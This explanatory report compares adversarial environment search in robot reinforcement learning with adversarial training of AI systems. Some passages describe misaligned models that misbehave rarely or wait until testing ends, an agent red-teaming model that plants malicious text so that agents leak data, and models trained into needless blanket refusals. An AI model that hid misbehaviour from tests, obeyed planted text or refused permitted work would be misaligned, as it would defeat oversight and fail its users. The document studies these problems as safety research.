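# Worst-case environment search as a model for adversarial training of advanced AI

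## What is worst-case environment search, and why compare it with training advanced AI?

Worst-case environment search is a method of training an artificial agent. A second process, the adversary, looks for the conditions in which the agent performs worst, and the agent then trains in those conditions. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score, and many of its experiments use simulated robots. Several proposals for making advanced AI systems safe have the same structure. A person or a program looks for situations in which the system misbehaves, and further training corrects the misbehavior.

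### The agent, its environment and the adversary

At each step, a reinforcement-learning agent receives information about the state of its environment, takes an action and gets a reward, a number that the designers have tied to progress on the task (such as distance walked). The policy, written π, is the rule that turns states into actions. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, and training adjusts the policy to increase the return.

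The environment has its own settings. In a robot simulator, these include the friction of the floor, the mass of the robot's torso and any wind, and the designers could have chosen other values for them. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) treats such free parameters as a set Θ, from which each choice θ gives one complete environment. The value of θ can change from one time step to the next, so a whole sequence of shoves against a robot counts as a single setting. The adversary searches Θ, which contains everything it may vary within the bounds the designers set.

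Let J(π, θ) stand for the return that policy π earns on average in environment θ. Worst-case training aims at the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\theta \in \Theta}\ J(\pi,\theta).$$

In the formula, the adversary finds the setting where a given policy gets its lowest return, and the designers want the policy whose lowest return is highest. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the classical version, in which the adversary chooses among transition laws, the rules that determine which state follows an action.

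Domain randomization does without an adversary. The designers fix a probability distribution D over Θ, draw a fresh environment from it for each episode, and train for the average:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim D}\,[J(\pi,\theta)].$$

Domain randomization and the max-min objective can select different policies. Suppose Θ contains ten equally likely floors, nine with good grip and one of ice. Policy A earns 100 on each of the nine but falls over on the ice and earns 0. Policy B walks more cautiously and earns 80 on every floor. Domain randomization selects A because its average return is higher (90 against 80). The max-min objective selects B because its lowest return is higher (80 against 0). Now suppose the designers forget to include ice in Θ. A's lowest return is then 100, so the max-min objective also selects A, and the robot falls over the first time it walks on ice. This happens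 even though the adversary finds the worst floor in Θ in both cases.

Training for the average can still work well. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained an object detector entirely on simulated images with unrealistic random textures. The detector located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. They reasoned that, with enough variety in the simulator, the real world may look to the model like one more variation. *What Transfers in Robot Learning* (He and Xu, 2026) recounts how other groups extended the idea from appearance to physics by randomizing mass, friction and delays.

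Much depends on the choice of D, however. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) found that a narrow band of variation around the normal values often improved performance in changed conditions, but widening it further could undo the gain. Wider ranges make the learning problem harder and give the agent less experience of each region. Dennis and colleagues point out a more basic limit, that good average performance doesn't guarantee good performance in a particular difficult setting.

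### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the random draw with an opponent. Robots trained in simulation often fail on real hardware because the simulated physics is slightly wrong, and nobody can list every error. The researchers borrowed the idea from control theory that an error in the physics acts like an extra force. For instance, a floor with more friction than expected acts like the expected floor plus a force at the contact points that opposes the motion. A robot that can withstand an opponent's well-aimed forces should therefore withstand many errors that nobody listed.

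The method, called RARL, trains two policies. The protagonist controls the robot and the adversary pushes it, and the adversary's reward at each step is the protagonist's reward with the sign reversed. Training alternates between improving the protagonist for some iterations against a frozen adversary and improving the adversary against a frozen protagonist. The adversary has to be updated too, because the protagonist could otherwise just learn to counter one particular pattern of pushes.

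The designers decided where the adversary could push. It could push only the foot of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and both feet of the two-legged Walker2D. On HalfCheetah it could push the feet and the torso, on a swimming robot the centre of the body, and in the fifth task the centre of a pole balanced on a moving cart. The adversary found pushes that a person might not think of first. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, it pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up even more to keep the pole from falling. A push the other way would have been easier to counter, because the cart could have slowed down.

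The designers also capped the adversary's force, and RARL's behavior depends heavily on that cap. With a cap of zero, RARL is ordinary training. With a very high cap, the adversary can stop the robot from succeeding at all, and learning becomes unstable. (Dennis and colleagues deal with impossible environments by rewarding the adversary for regret, the gap between the agent's return and the best achievable one.) Between these extremes, a stronger adversary concentrates training on a smaller and worse share of what can happen, so in practice RARL raises the lower tail of the returns and only approximates the strict minimum in the formula. He and Xu judge that this caution helps when the target conditions are unknown and failure would be serious, and unnecessarily reduces performance otherwise.

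Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random starting points and compared them with policies trained by the same learning algorithm without an adversary. Even when tested without an adversary, the RARL policies had a better mean return on the four harder tasks. The best single policies were closer. RARL's best scored 5,854 against 5,418 on Walker2D and 5,444 against 5,093 on HalfCheetah, but was slightly behind on Hopper (3,590 against 3,614) and on the swimmer. The researchers then trained new adversaries against the finished policies, and the RARL policies held up better, as expected. The more interesting tests changed the robot's mass and the floor's friction, which the adversary could not alter during training. The RARL policies again lost less of their return than the ordinary ones.

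These experiments compared adversarial training only with training under no disturbance. Without a third group of robots trained under random pushes, the results can't show whether searching for the worst push helps more than being pushed at random. Later work gives some reason to doubt that it does. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) reports that RARL's adversary can learn faster than the protagonist, which makes the disturbances too aggressive and training unstable. When Chen and colleagues ran 20 algorithms, including RARL, through a common set of tests, a version of domain randomization came first on changes to the physics, the kind of change RARL was built for. That version used a different underlying learning algorithm, so the ranking doesn't settle whether the search helps. As a group, the robust methods beat standard ones by 10.3 points of normalized score under the mildest changes and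 by 5.1 under the most severe, and both groups scored lower as the changes became more severe.

### Why a good average is not enough

If a warehouse robot drops one box in a thousand, its owner can be satisfied with its average performance. But *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022) considers settings where a single failure could be catastrophic, so the goal is to have none during deployment, when the system is in real use. According to the paper, a failure can survive ordinary training and testing if it occurs only in situations unlike those in the training data, or if it occurs in familiar situations but too rarely for anyone to notice.

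The second kind can easily get through testing. Ziegler's team built a filter to stop a language model from continuing stories with an injury to a character, and estimated that about 0.003% of the continuations that passed their first filter were still injurious. If a system fails at that rate and its uses are independent, a test of 1,000 cases will show no failure about 97% of the time, but the chance of at least one failure in 100,000 uses is about 95%. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models answer billions a day.

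Jones and colleagues respond by sampling many answers to each test query, estimating how likely each query is to produce the bad behaviour, and extrapolating from the riskiest queries to a much larger set. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. But the method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, which excludes failures in unfamiliar situations. An adversary doesn't need this assumption and can find bad cases that random sampling would almost never produce, provided they are in its search space.

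In adversarial training, an adversary finds inputs on which the system does especially badly, and the system trains on them, usually over several rounds. In the injury experiment, the adversaries were mostly paid human writers, who were later given a tool that suggested word changes. Adversarial training halved the rate at which writers with the tool could produce failures. On randomly chosen stories, the measured failure rate went from 0.003% to 0.002%, but the uncertainty was too large to tell whether it had really changed. The average failure rate therefore did not reveal the improvement against the writers.

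For advanced AI, the concern goes beyond rare mistakes. A system is aligned, as the term is used here, if it is trying to do what its operators want, and Ziegler and colleagues worry most about systems that work against their operators. They expect accidental mistakes to become less common as systems become more capable, and deliberate misbehaviour to become more dangerous. A misaligned system might misbehave so rarely that tests are unlikely to catch it, or wait until its inputs make clear that the testing is over. In both cases its average score during training could be excellent. This is why many proposals for aligning powerful systems include adversarial training, and why it is worth re-examining what people have learned from using adversaries to train robots.

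### The comparison, and the claim to test

This report compares the robot simulator with three lines of work on AI systems. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which builds on a proposal by Paul Christiano, lets the adversary supply a description of a situation, called a pseudo-input, when nobody could construct the situation itself. In the version of latent adversarial training used in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024), the adversary changes the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, instead of its input. Agent red-teaming attacks AI systems that carry out tasks with files, web pages and other tools. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to plant malicious text in the material such an agent reads.

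| Case | What the adversary varies | What limits it | What counts as failure | What training updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot simulator: Pinto and colleagues | Forces on the robot's body | Points of attack and a maximum force, both chosen by the designers | A lower return on the robot's task | The robot's policy and, in alternation, the adversary's |
| Relaxed adversarial training: *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* | Descriptions of situations | Rules on which descriptions are admissible, or a weight for how likely a situation is in deployment | Behaviour that an overseer judges unacceptable; honest mistakes do not count | The model, through a penalty on unacceptable behaviour |
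| Latent adversarial training: Casper and colleagues | Activations at one chosen layer | A maximum size ε for the change, and the range of activations seen in the current batch of data | A higher loss, meaning a worse match with the correct output | The model's weights |
| Agent red-teaming: Wallace and colleagues | One tool response, or a set of unprivileged files | No access to privileged files; checks on validity and sometimes on format or length | The agent carries out the attacker's assigned goal, such as leaking private data | Attacker and defenders together; later, OpenAI's production model |

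The second and third columns together describe Θ in each case, and people wrote every entry in them before any search began. This suggests that the adversary's search space acts as an unstated specification of which failures training removes and which it leaves alone. Nobody working on Hopper wrote down that the robot must withstand shoves to the foot up to a certain strength but may do as it likes if a motor stalls, yet choosing the foot and capping the force may have had much the same effect. Agent red-teaming is more explicit, since each training environment for OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) comes with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker controls and what counts as a successful attack. But the threat model does not list the failures that remain outside the attacker's reach.

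RARL is evidence against the simplest version of the claim. Its adversary could not change friction or mass, yet the robots became more robust to changes in both. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) reports a similar result for language-model agents that use tools. Training with random disturbances closed about 27% of the performance gap caused by a type of runtime error that was absent from training, apparently because the agents had learned to keep retrying. In each case, a response that the agent learned inside the search space also worked outside it. The claim should therefore hold best for failures that call for a response which nothing in Θ rewards, and for failures that do not raise the adversary's score. A robot that earned a high return in a way its designers disliked would be an example of the second kind, because RARL's adversary gains only when the return falls.

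## What should the adversary be rewarded for finding?

Without a cap on its force, an adversary like RARL's does best by making success impossible. Dennis and colleagues showed this with mazes in which the adversary placed the walls, the goal and the agent. When they rewarded it only for lowering the agent's score, its best strategy was to wall off the goal. The agent then scored zero whatever it did, so it had nothing to learn from.

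### Regret instead of a low score

An impossible environment undermines the max-min objective even when the search is perfect. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car. Suppose Θ includes a snowstorm so severe, and a starting speed so high, that the car loses its grip under every policy. Every policy then has the same worst-case score, so a good driver scores no higher than a policy that does nothing. A policy that trains only on the storm also never learns to drive in weather where it could have stayed safe.

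The designers could leave impossible settings out of Θ, but they would first have to know which ones are impossible. According to So and colleagues, that is too hard to compute exactly for a complicated robot.

Regret deals with the problem by comparing the agent's return with the best return that any policy could achieve in the same environment:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi,\theta)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\theta)-J(\pi,\theta).$$

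Minimax regret selects the policy whose largest regret over Θ is smallest:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\theta\in\Theta}\ \text{Regret}(\pi,\theta).$$

If the adversary walls off the goal, the best achievable return and the agent's return are both zero, so the regret is zero and the adversary gets no reward. It also gets no reward for an environment that the agent already handles as well as possible. To be rewarded, it has to find an environment where the agent fails and another policy would not.

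The table compares two policies in three environments, the third of which is impossible. The average weights the environments at 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Lowest return | Weighted average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best achievable | 10 | 6 | 0 | | | |
| Policy A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.0 | 6 |
| Policy B | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 6.55 | 3 |

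The two policies tie on lowest return because neither can score in environment 3. A has the higher average return because it is excellent in the common environment, though it is useless in environment 2. B is better by minimax regret because it gives up 3 points in environment 1 and 1 point in environment 2, whereas A gives up all 6 points available in environment 2.

A is still the sensible choice if the weights are right and a failure in environment 2 is tolerable. Minimax regret also depends on how returns are scaled in each environment. If every return in environment 1 were ten times larger, B's regret there would be 30, and A would become the minimax regret choice. An adversary that seeks regret picks environments where the designers' reward function puts the most points at stake, so its choice depends on the scale of that function as well as the contents of Θ.

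Dennis and colleagues trace these rules to an older literature on decisions under ignorance, where nobody can assign trustworthy probabilities to the possibilities. They attribute the max-min rule to Abraham Wald and minimax regret to Leonard Savage, and they match domain randomization to Laplace's principle of treating all possibilities as equally likely. They also prove that minimax regret has an advantage over the other two under certain conditions. Suppose that every success scores higher than every failure, and that the gap between the worst success and the best failure is wider than the spread of scores within either group. Suppose also that some policy succeeds wherever success is possible. Then every minimax-regret policy also succeeds wherever success is possible, because the always-successful policy's regret is always smaller than the gap, while a policy that fails in a solvable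 environment has a regret there at least as large as the gap.

Reweighting the average can't reproduce this result. In one of their examples, a policy scores 75 in each of five environments, which counts as success. Five other policies each score 0 in a different environment and 100 in the other four. Whatever weights the designers choose, at least one of these five policies averages 80 or more, so it beats the only policy that never fails.

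### How PAIRED estimates and uses regret

Dennis and colleagues call the automatic choice of training environments, adapted to the current agent, unsupervised environment design. Their algorithm for it is PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design). The protagonist is the agent that the designers want to train. PAIRED adds a second agent, the antagonist, whose score stands in for the best achievable one. In the maze experiments, each round of training went as follows:

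1. The adversary built a maze on a grid of 13 by 13 tiles. Its first move placed the agent, its second placed the goal, and each of the next 50 placed a wall.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempted the maze several times, seeing only the small area around them.
3. The algorithm estimated regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusted the adversary and the antagonist to increase this number, and the protagonist to reduce it.

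In one variant, both agents trained on the ordinary maze reward and only the adversary trained on regret. Agents trained this way learned to solve longer mazes, but the main transfer tests used agents trained on regret.

PAIRED also tends to produce a curriculum. The reward for reaching the goal shrinks with the time taken, so the antagonist gets more reward in a short maze than in a long one. The adversary therefore gets the most reward for the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails. Once the protagonist learns to solve that maze, the adversary has to build a harder one.

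The equilibrium theorem describes what PAIRED would achieve under ideal training. Suppose the protagonist, antagonist and adversary reach a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Suppose also that the antagonist and adversary could not do better against this protagonist by changing both their strategies at once. Then the protagonist's policy is a minimax-regret policy. The proof treats the antagonist and adversary as a single player. This leaves a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so the standard minimax theorem applies.

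Both conditions are hard to meet. Learning with several agents may never reach an equilibrium, as the paper acknowledges. If the players do reach one but the antagonist and adversary aren't coordinated, the protagonist is only guaranteed to do at least as well as the antagonist in every environment, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly. Dennis and colleagues also tried two other ways of estimating regret that broke the coordination by letting the best agent in a group act as the antagonist. Both did worse than the original method but better than max-min training and domain randomization.

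The main test used human-designed mazes that no agent had seen in training. Every method handled the easy layouts. On a hard one called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents whose adversary was trained to minimize their score and 0% for domain randomization. On another, called Maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%. Each figure comes from five training runs with ten trials per run, so PAIRED's 18% is about nine successes in 50. Dennis and colleagues chose their training settings using other hand-made mazes, including a different labyrinth.

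In a second experiment, the researchers let the adversary twist the Hopper robot's joints and raised the adversary's strength over 300 rounds until it matched the robot's own. At full strength, the adversary that sought low scores drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there. PAIRED's adversary left the task possible without a hand-tuned cap on its strength, and the robots trained against it coped better when the physics changed.

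Even when the adversary is rewarded for regret, how it moves through Θ can matter as much as which environments Θ contains. In an alternative version of the maze experiment, the adversary chose the contents of the grid tile by tile. It could build every maze that the original adversary could, and more. But the longest paths that its agents learned to solve averaged about 2 steps, against about 15 in the original version. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained adversary with these moves mostly builds impossible mazes. Regret is zero in all of them, so the adversary gets no signal about how to improve.

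### When the largest regret can't fall any further

Minimax regret can also leave policies tied. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent but have the goal at opposite ends. The right choice earns 1 and the wrong one loses 1. The agent can only guess, so it averages 0, while a policy that knew which maze it was in would earn 1. The agent's regret is therefore 1 in both mazes, and training cannot reduce it. Regret in the ordinary mazes in the same search space never exceeds 0.9, because the reward there is at most 0.9. Policies that guess in the T-shaped mazes therefore have the same maximum regret, however well or badly they do in the ordinary ones.

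An adversary that seeks the highest regret will keep choosing the two T-mazes, from which the agent has nothing left to learn. An agent that solves every ordinary maze has the same maximum regret as one that solves none. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

Their remedy, ReMiDi, works in stages. It first finds a policy and an adversary in equilibrium, as before. It then fixes the policy's behaviour in every situation that could arise in the environments the adversary chose, and removes those environments. A new adversary searches the rest for high regret, and the policy may change only where its observations rule out the removed environments. Further stages repeat this. Beukman and colleagues prove that the final policy keeps the original bound on regret, and that no stage increases the largest regret in the remaining environments.

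The researchers compared ReMiDi with a version of Prioritised Level Replay (PLR), a method that generates environments at random, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring ones for training. In one game, the agent had to pull the correct one of 64 levers. The adversary could show the answer or hide it, and hiding it made the stakes ten times larger. PLR trained almost entirely on hidden answers, so its agent learned to guess and failed when the answer was visible. ReMiDi's agent guessed equally well when the answer was hidden and made no mistakes when it was visible. The researchers also gave simulated robots a walking task and a second task in which the robot had to guess an arbitrary action for a large reward or penalty. Over ten runs, one of these robots, HalfCheetah, scored an average of 321 on walking when trained with ReMiDi and −19 when trained with PLR.

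Beukman and colleagues built these tests to contain regret that training can't remove, and they say such regret has not been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. Their method also requires checking whether a sequence of observations could have come from an environment it has already set aside, which is easy in a lever game and hard almost everywhere else. The blindfold experiment is another reason for caution. The adversary could blank out everything the agent saw, and PLR trained almost exclusively on blindfolded mazes. Its agents still solved many test mazes, though fewer than ReMiDi's did.

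### Estimating regret when nobody knows the best score

In the experiments on stagnation, the adversaries received the exact regret. Calculating it requires the best achievable score, which nobody knows outside small problems. *TRACED* (2025), which proposes a new estimate of regret, describes two common substitutes. Maximum Monte Carlo takes the highest return the agent has achieved in an environment and subtracts the return predicted by the agent's value function, a learned estimate of the reward still to come. Positive value loss measures how much better an episode went than the value function predicted, ignoring the places where it went worse.

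In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested what these substitutes measure. They collected 2,500 layouts for a simulated robot that navigates by laser scanner, spread evenly from those the robot never solved to those it always solved. They expected a useful score to be highest in the middle, where the robot sometimes succeeds. Maximum Monte Carlo did not follow this pattern and tended to rise slightly with the success rate. Positive value loss followed it weakly, but was so noisy that it also ranked many mastered layouts highly. Much of the training therefore went on tasks the robot could already do. The researchers suspect that the value function is the cause, because a robot that sees little of its surroundings predicts its own returns badly.

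They also ran a version with nearly exact regret, which scored each layout by the robot's failure rate and drew only from solvable layouts. It performed very well. Without the solvability filter, the same score led to poor performance because impossible layouts ranked highest. These results support the theory of regret and show that the weakness is in the estimates.

Rutherford and colleagues instead propose Sampling for Learnability, which replaces regret with the score p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the agent solves the environment. The score is zero for environments the agent always or never solves and peaks at 0.25 when it succeeds half the time. They tested trained robots on 10,000 random solvable layouts and compared the methods on the few per cent of layouts where each did worst. Robots trained with Sampling for Learnability did better there than those trained with the usual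 regret estimates or domain randomization, although all the methods had similar averages. Later comparisons also cast some doubt on PAIRED's large margin over domain randomization. In the same paper's maze tests, which included domain randomization, most methods performed about equally on hand-designed mazes but differed in the worst cases.

Learnability, p(1 − p), has serious drawbacks for safety work. A situation in which a system fails once in a thousand attempts scores about 0.001, however bad the failure is, so the adversary will pass over it. Regret, by contrast, grows with the severity of the failure. Learnability also fails to exclude ambiguous cases, since a T-maze in which the agent guesses right half the time gets the top score of 0.25.

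*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) returns to estimating regret. Its measure, maximised negative advantage, is based on moments when an agent's predicted return rises and then falls sharply. Suppose the value function predicts a return of 0.8 as the agent comes near a key, and 0.1 after it has wandered off. The peak is evidence that 0.8 was achievable, and the drop of 0.7 becomes part of the regret estimate. In mazes where a locked door sometimes blocked the way to the goal, this estimate made PLR the best of the existing methods, while PLR with either older estimate did extremely badly. Sampling for Learnability also did poorly. Mead and colleagues suggest that it discards too much information because it uses only whether an episode ended in success.

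Their estimate can still be wrong, because a value function may predict a high return in a maze that has no solution. They therefore set the score to zero for any maze the agent has never solved. This excludes impossible mazes, but also solvable ones in which the agent always fails. In a safety setting, a failure that happens every time would be among the most important to find.

So and colleagues send more training to such cases instead. Their method learns to classify settings as feasible or infeasible. In a deterministic simulator, a single safe run proves that a setting is feasible, but a crash may only mean that the current policy is bad. Part of the training therefore goes to feasible settings where the policy still does badly, and part to settings that the classifier currently considers infeasible, in case they are merely hard. On a Hopper task with a gap between two platforms, the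 method came to spend about a third of its samples on the gap, and the robot learned to recover there. PAIRED and three other environment design methods did not concentrate on the gap. Across several simulated tasks, the new method made over 50% more of the difficult starting conditions safe than the best earlier method did. It depends on a deterministic simulator and on safety being the robot's only objective.

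### Impossible and ambiguous requests to a language model

An adversary for a language model can have the same faulty incentive as the maze builder. Suppose it earns a reward for every response that a grader marks as a failure. It could then ask for the exact wording of a document the model has never seen. If the grader fails both invented answers and admissions of ignorance, the adversary earns its reward whatever the model says. As with a maze whose goal is walled off, the model learns nothing useful because it has no way to succeed.

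Ambiguous requests correspond to the T-mazes. Two people might ask, in identical words, which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed, one to clean a bathroom safely and the other to hurt somebody. If the grader is given the asker's purpose and the model isn't, the adversary can choose whichever purpose makes the model's answer wrong. A large penalty for these cases could focus most of the training on them, as it did in the lever game, and leave the model worse at requests whose purpose is clear.

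The more practical danger is a grader that never counts refusal as a failure. In Ziegler and colleagues' injury experiment, a filter that rejected every continuation would have let no injury through, and no writer could have beaten it. Max-min training rewards this caution even when taking a small risk would bring a large benefit. In another of Dennis and colleagues' examples, one policy scores 0 in both of two environments, while a second scores 100 in the first and −1 in the second. The max-min objective selects the first policy. If that policy is a model that refuses everything, avoiding a one-point loss in one environment has meant losing 100 points of usefulness in the other. Minimax regret selects the second policy, because its largest regret is 1 and the first policy's is 100.

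A natural fix is to reward the adversary only when someone can show that a good response existed. A second model could serve as the antagonist, and the adversary would be rewarded when this model handles a request well and the model being trained doesn't. (OpenAI's GPT-Red environments also limit what the attacker can be rewarded for, by checking that attacks are valid.) To exclude the ambiguous cases as well, the second model should have no information that the model being trained lacks, and the grader should judge both on what they could have known.

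This repair would still depend on the antagonist, as PAIRED does. If both models learned from similar data and share a blind spot, they fail together and the adversary gets no reward for exposing it. If the second model has learned to exploit flaws in the grader, it would get high scores, and the first model would appear to have high regret wherever it answered honestly. Training would then push the first model to exploit the grader too.

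### Regret and acceptability

Paul Christiano's notion of acceptability sets a weaker standard for the model. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* presents it as meeting two conditions. A model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high average reward should be good enough for its operators, and requiring acceptable behaviour should not make a hard problem much harder. Honest mistakes are acceptable, and so is failing to do anything interesting. The adversary looks only for unacceptable behaviour, such as deceiving the operators.

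The choice between regret and acceptability changes what the adversary looks for. An adversary that seeks regret is rewarded for every missed opportunity, so it may spend its effort on clumsy translations unless the designers have assigned deception a much larger loss. An adversary that looks for unacceptable behaviour ignores clumsy translations, and the designers don't have to measure deception and bad translation on the same scale. They do need a judge who can recognise unacceptable behaviour, and such behaviour must be avoidable in every situation the adversary can present. In *learning with catastrophes*, Christiano assumes that some policies never lead to catastrophe whatever the environment does, and aims to match the reward of the best of them. This assumption is like requiring a maze to be solvable, and an adversary with a wide enough search space could make it false.

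A model that refuses every request passes the acceptability test on all of them. Christiano's scheme relies on its other requirement, high average reward, to rule that model out, and this should be enough. But high average reward offers less protection against a model that refuses only unusual requests. Suppose a model earns 1 for each useful answer and 0 for each refusal, and it refuses all harmless questions about poisons, which make up 1% of its traffic. Its average reward falls only from 1.00 to 0.99, and the adversary isn't rewarded for reporting the refusals because they count as acceptable. An adversary rewarded for finding regret would find a regret of 1 on each of these questions.

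That suggests using two adversaries, one rewarded for finding unacceptable behaviour and the other for finding regret on harmless requests, so that training against the first doesn't make the agent refuse needlessly. The second could also catch some agents that competently pursue the wrong goal, as long as Θ contains a situation where doing so reduces their reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies minimax regret to that problem.

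## How does the search space decide which failures training removes?

The need for Θ to contain a situation that exposes the failure isn't peculiar to wrong goals. It applies to every kind of failure, and it follows from the formulas. Suppose two robots take the same actions in every situation that can arise in Θ. Θ does not include ice, where one robot would slow down and the other would run. Their policies, π₁ and π₂, earn the same return in every environment θ in Θ, and therefore

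$$\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\text{Regret}(\pi_1,\theta)=\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\text{Regret}(\pi_2,\theta).$$

The robots also have the same lowest return and the same average return over Θ, however the environments are weighted. A stronger adversary doesn't help, because the careful robot doesn't get a higher return than the other in any environment in Θ.

Testing has the same limit. If two hypotheses about a language model's underlying objectives predict the same distribution of test results, no rule based on those results can decide between them, even if the hypotheses imply very different behaviour outside the test (Santos-Grueiro, 2026, *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*).

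An agent's competence in training narrows down what it will do elsewhere, but not always enough to predict its choices. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives a medical example in which an AI system chooses between two treatments, and the patient's blood pressure also affects the outcome. In the training population, treatment 1 succeeds for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, and the system has learned these rates correctly. Its owners now want to use it on patients taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed value. Two models of the disease fit the training data equally well. In one, treatment 1 works for 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. The system would have made the same choices in training whichever model it relied on, but it would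 prescribe different treatments to the new patients depending on the model.

Bellot and colleagues prove that if an agent understands the effects of its decisions in several environments, observers can put tighter bounds on its preferences in a new one. But if the agent learns only that something has changed, and not how, its earlier behaviour rules out no decision.

### What has to happen for a failure to disappear

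Including a failure in Θ is only the start. Training removes the failure if four conditions hold:

1. Θ can express it. Some setting of the free parameters produces a situation in which the system fails.
2. The search reaches it. The adversary finds such a setting in the time it has.
3. The scoring counts it. The adversary earns a reward for the failure, and the system loses one.
4. The update generalizes. The correction changes the system's behaviour in related situations as well as in the case the adversary found.

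An AI assistant might send salary records to anyone who claims to be an auditor. If the false claims arrive by email and the adversary can edit only web pages, Θ can't express the failure. An adversary that can write emails may still spend all its time asking for passwords and never try the auditor story. If it tries the story from a company address, a grader that counts only leaks to outsiders will pass the response. Even a successful round of training may teach the assistant to refuse people who claim to be auditors but still send the records to anyone who claims to be a lawyer.

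Dennis and colleagues' tile-by-tile maze builder rarely reaches the useful part of its own Θ. Mead and colleagues expect this problem to grow with the size of the environment, because it becomes harder for the adversary to learn which of its many choices made a level difficult. Regret stagnation can also leave much of Θ unvisited.

Regret is also a crude way to count failures. Suppose an agent earns 60 in each of two environments where the best achievable return is 100. Without the agent, the value would have been 50 in the first environment and 90 in the second. The agent's regret is 40 in both, even though it did some good in the first and considerable damage in the second. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, criticize comparisons with the best achievable value for this reason. They propose to measure harm relative to the value that would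 result if nobody deployed the agent. They measure catastrophe by how far performance falls from that value towards the value of a world that bears no relation to human preferences, in which the benefits of past human effort are gone.

Training can also remove a failure outside Θ if that failure has the same remedy as one inside Θ, as happened with changed friction in the RARL experiments. The four conditions therefore don't all have to hold for the exact failure that worries the designers. Designers who count on a shared remedy are relying on the fourth condition to make up for the first.

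### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A shared remedy is less likely when the failure comes from a wrong goal. In goal misgeneralization, an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The standard example is a mouse trained in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" nearly always require the same moves. If the cheese is later moved, a mouse that has learned the second goal will still run efficiently to the corner. Practice at finding short routes or handling awkward walls won't correct that goal, and may only help the mouse reach the corner faster.

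*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that simple agents behave consistently even in situations that their training never constrained. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in a maze, then trained most of them on a second target. They placed each agent in new mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. Nothing in training had taught the agents to choose between two objects. Even so, when each object was given a single score per agent, fitted on some of the pairs, the scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

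The preferences also depended on factors that the reward did not specify. Agents usually gave shape more weight than colour, and they continued to value features of their first target after training on the second. So when several goals earn the same reward, the one a network learns can depend on which features it picks up most easily and on the order of its training. Brown and Young worked with small networks in toy mazes, so their findings about shape and colour may not carry over to other systems.

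### Average return, regret and rare environments

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues study whether a different training objective can break such ties in favour of the intended goal. They call the unintended goal a proxy goal and classify environments by whether pursuing it leads to worse results.

An environment is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one. A maze with the cheese in the corner is an example, because any shortest route to the corner is a shortest route to the cheese. A distinguishing environment is one where pursuing the proxy goal can cost the agent intended reward. More exactly, θ is distinguishing by a margin C if some policy π̃ that is optimal for the proxy goal in θ has

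$$\text{Regret}(\tilde\pi,\theta)>C,$$

where the intended goal determines the regret. Most mazes with the cheese away from the corner meet this definition. A maze where walls cut off the cheese completely does not, since every policy scores zero there.

The researchers assume that a training environment is distinguishing with a small probability α, and a deployment environment with a larger probability β. They also assume that training is imperfect, so it may stop at any policy whose value on the training objective is within ε of the best.

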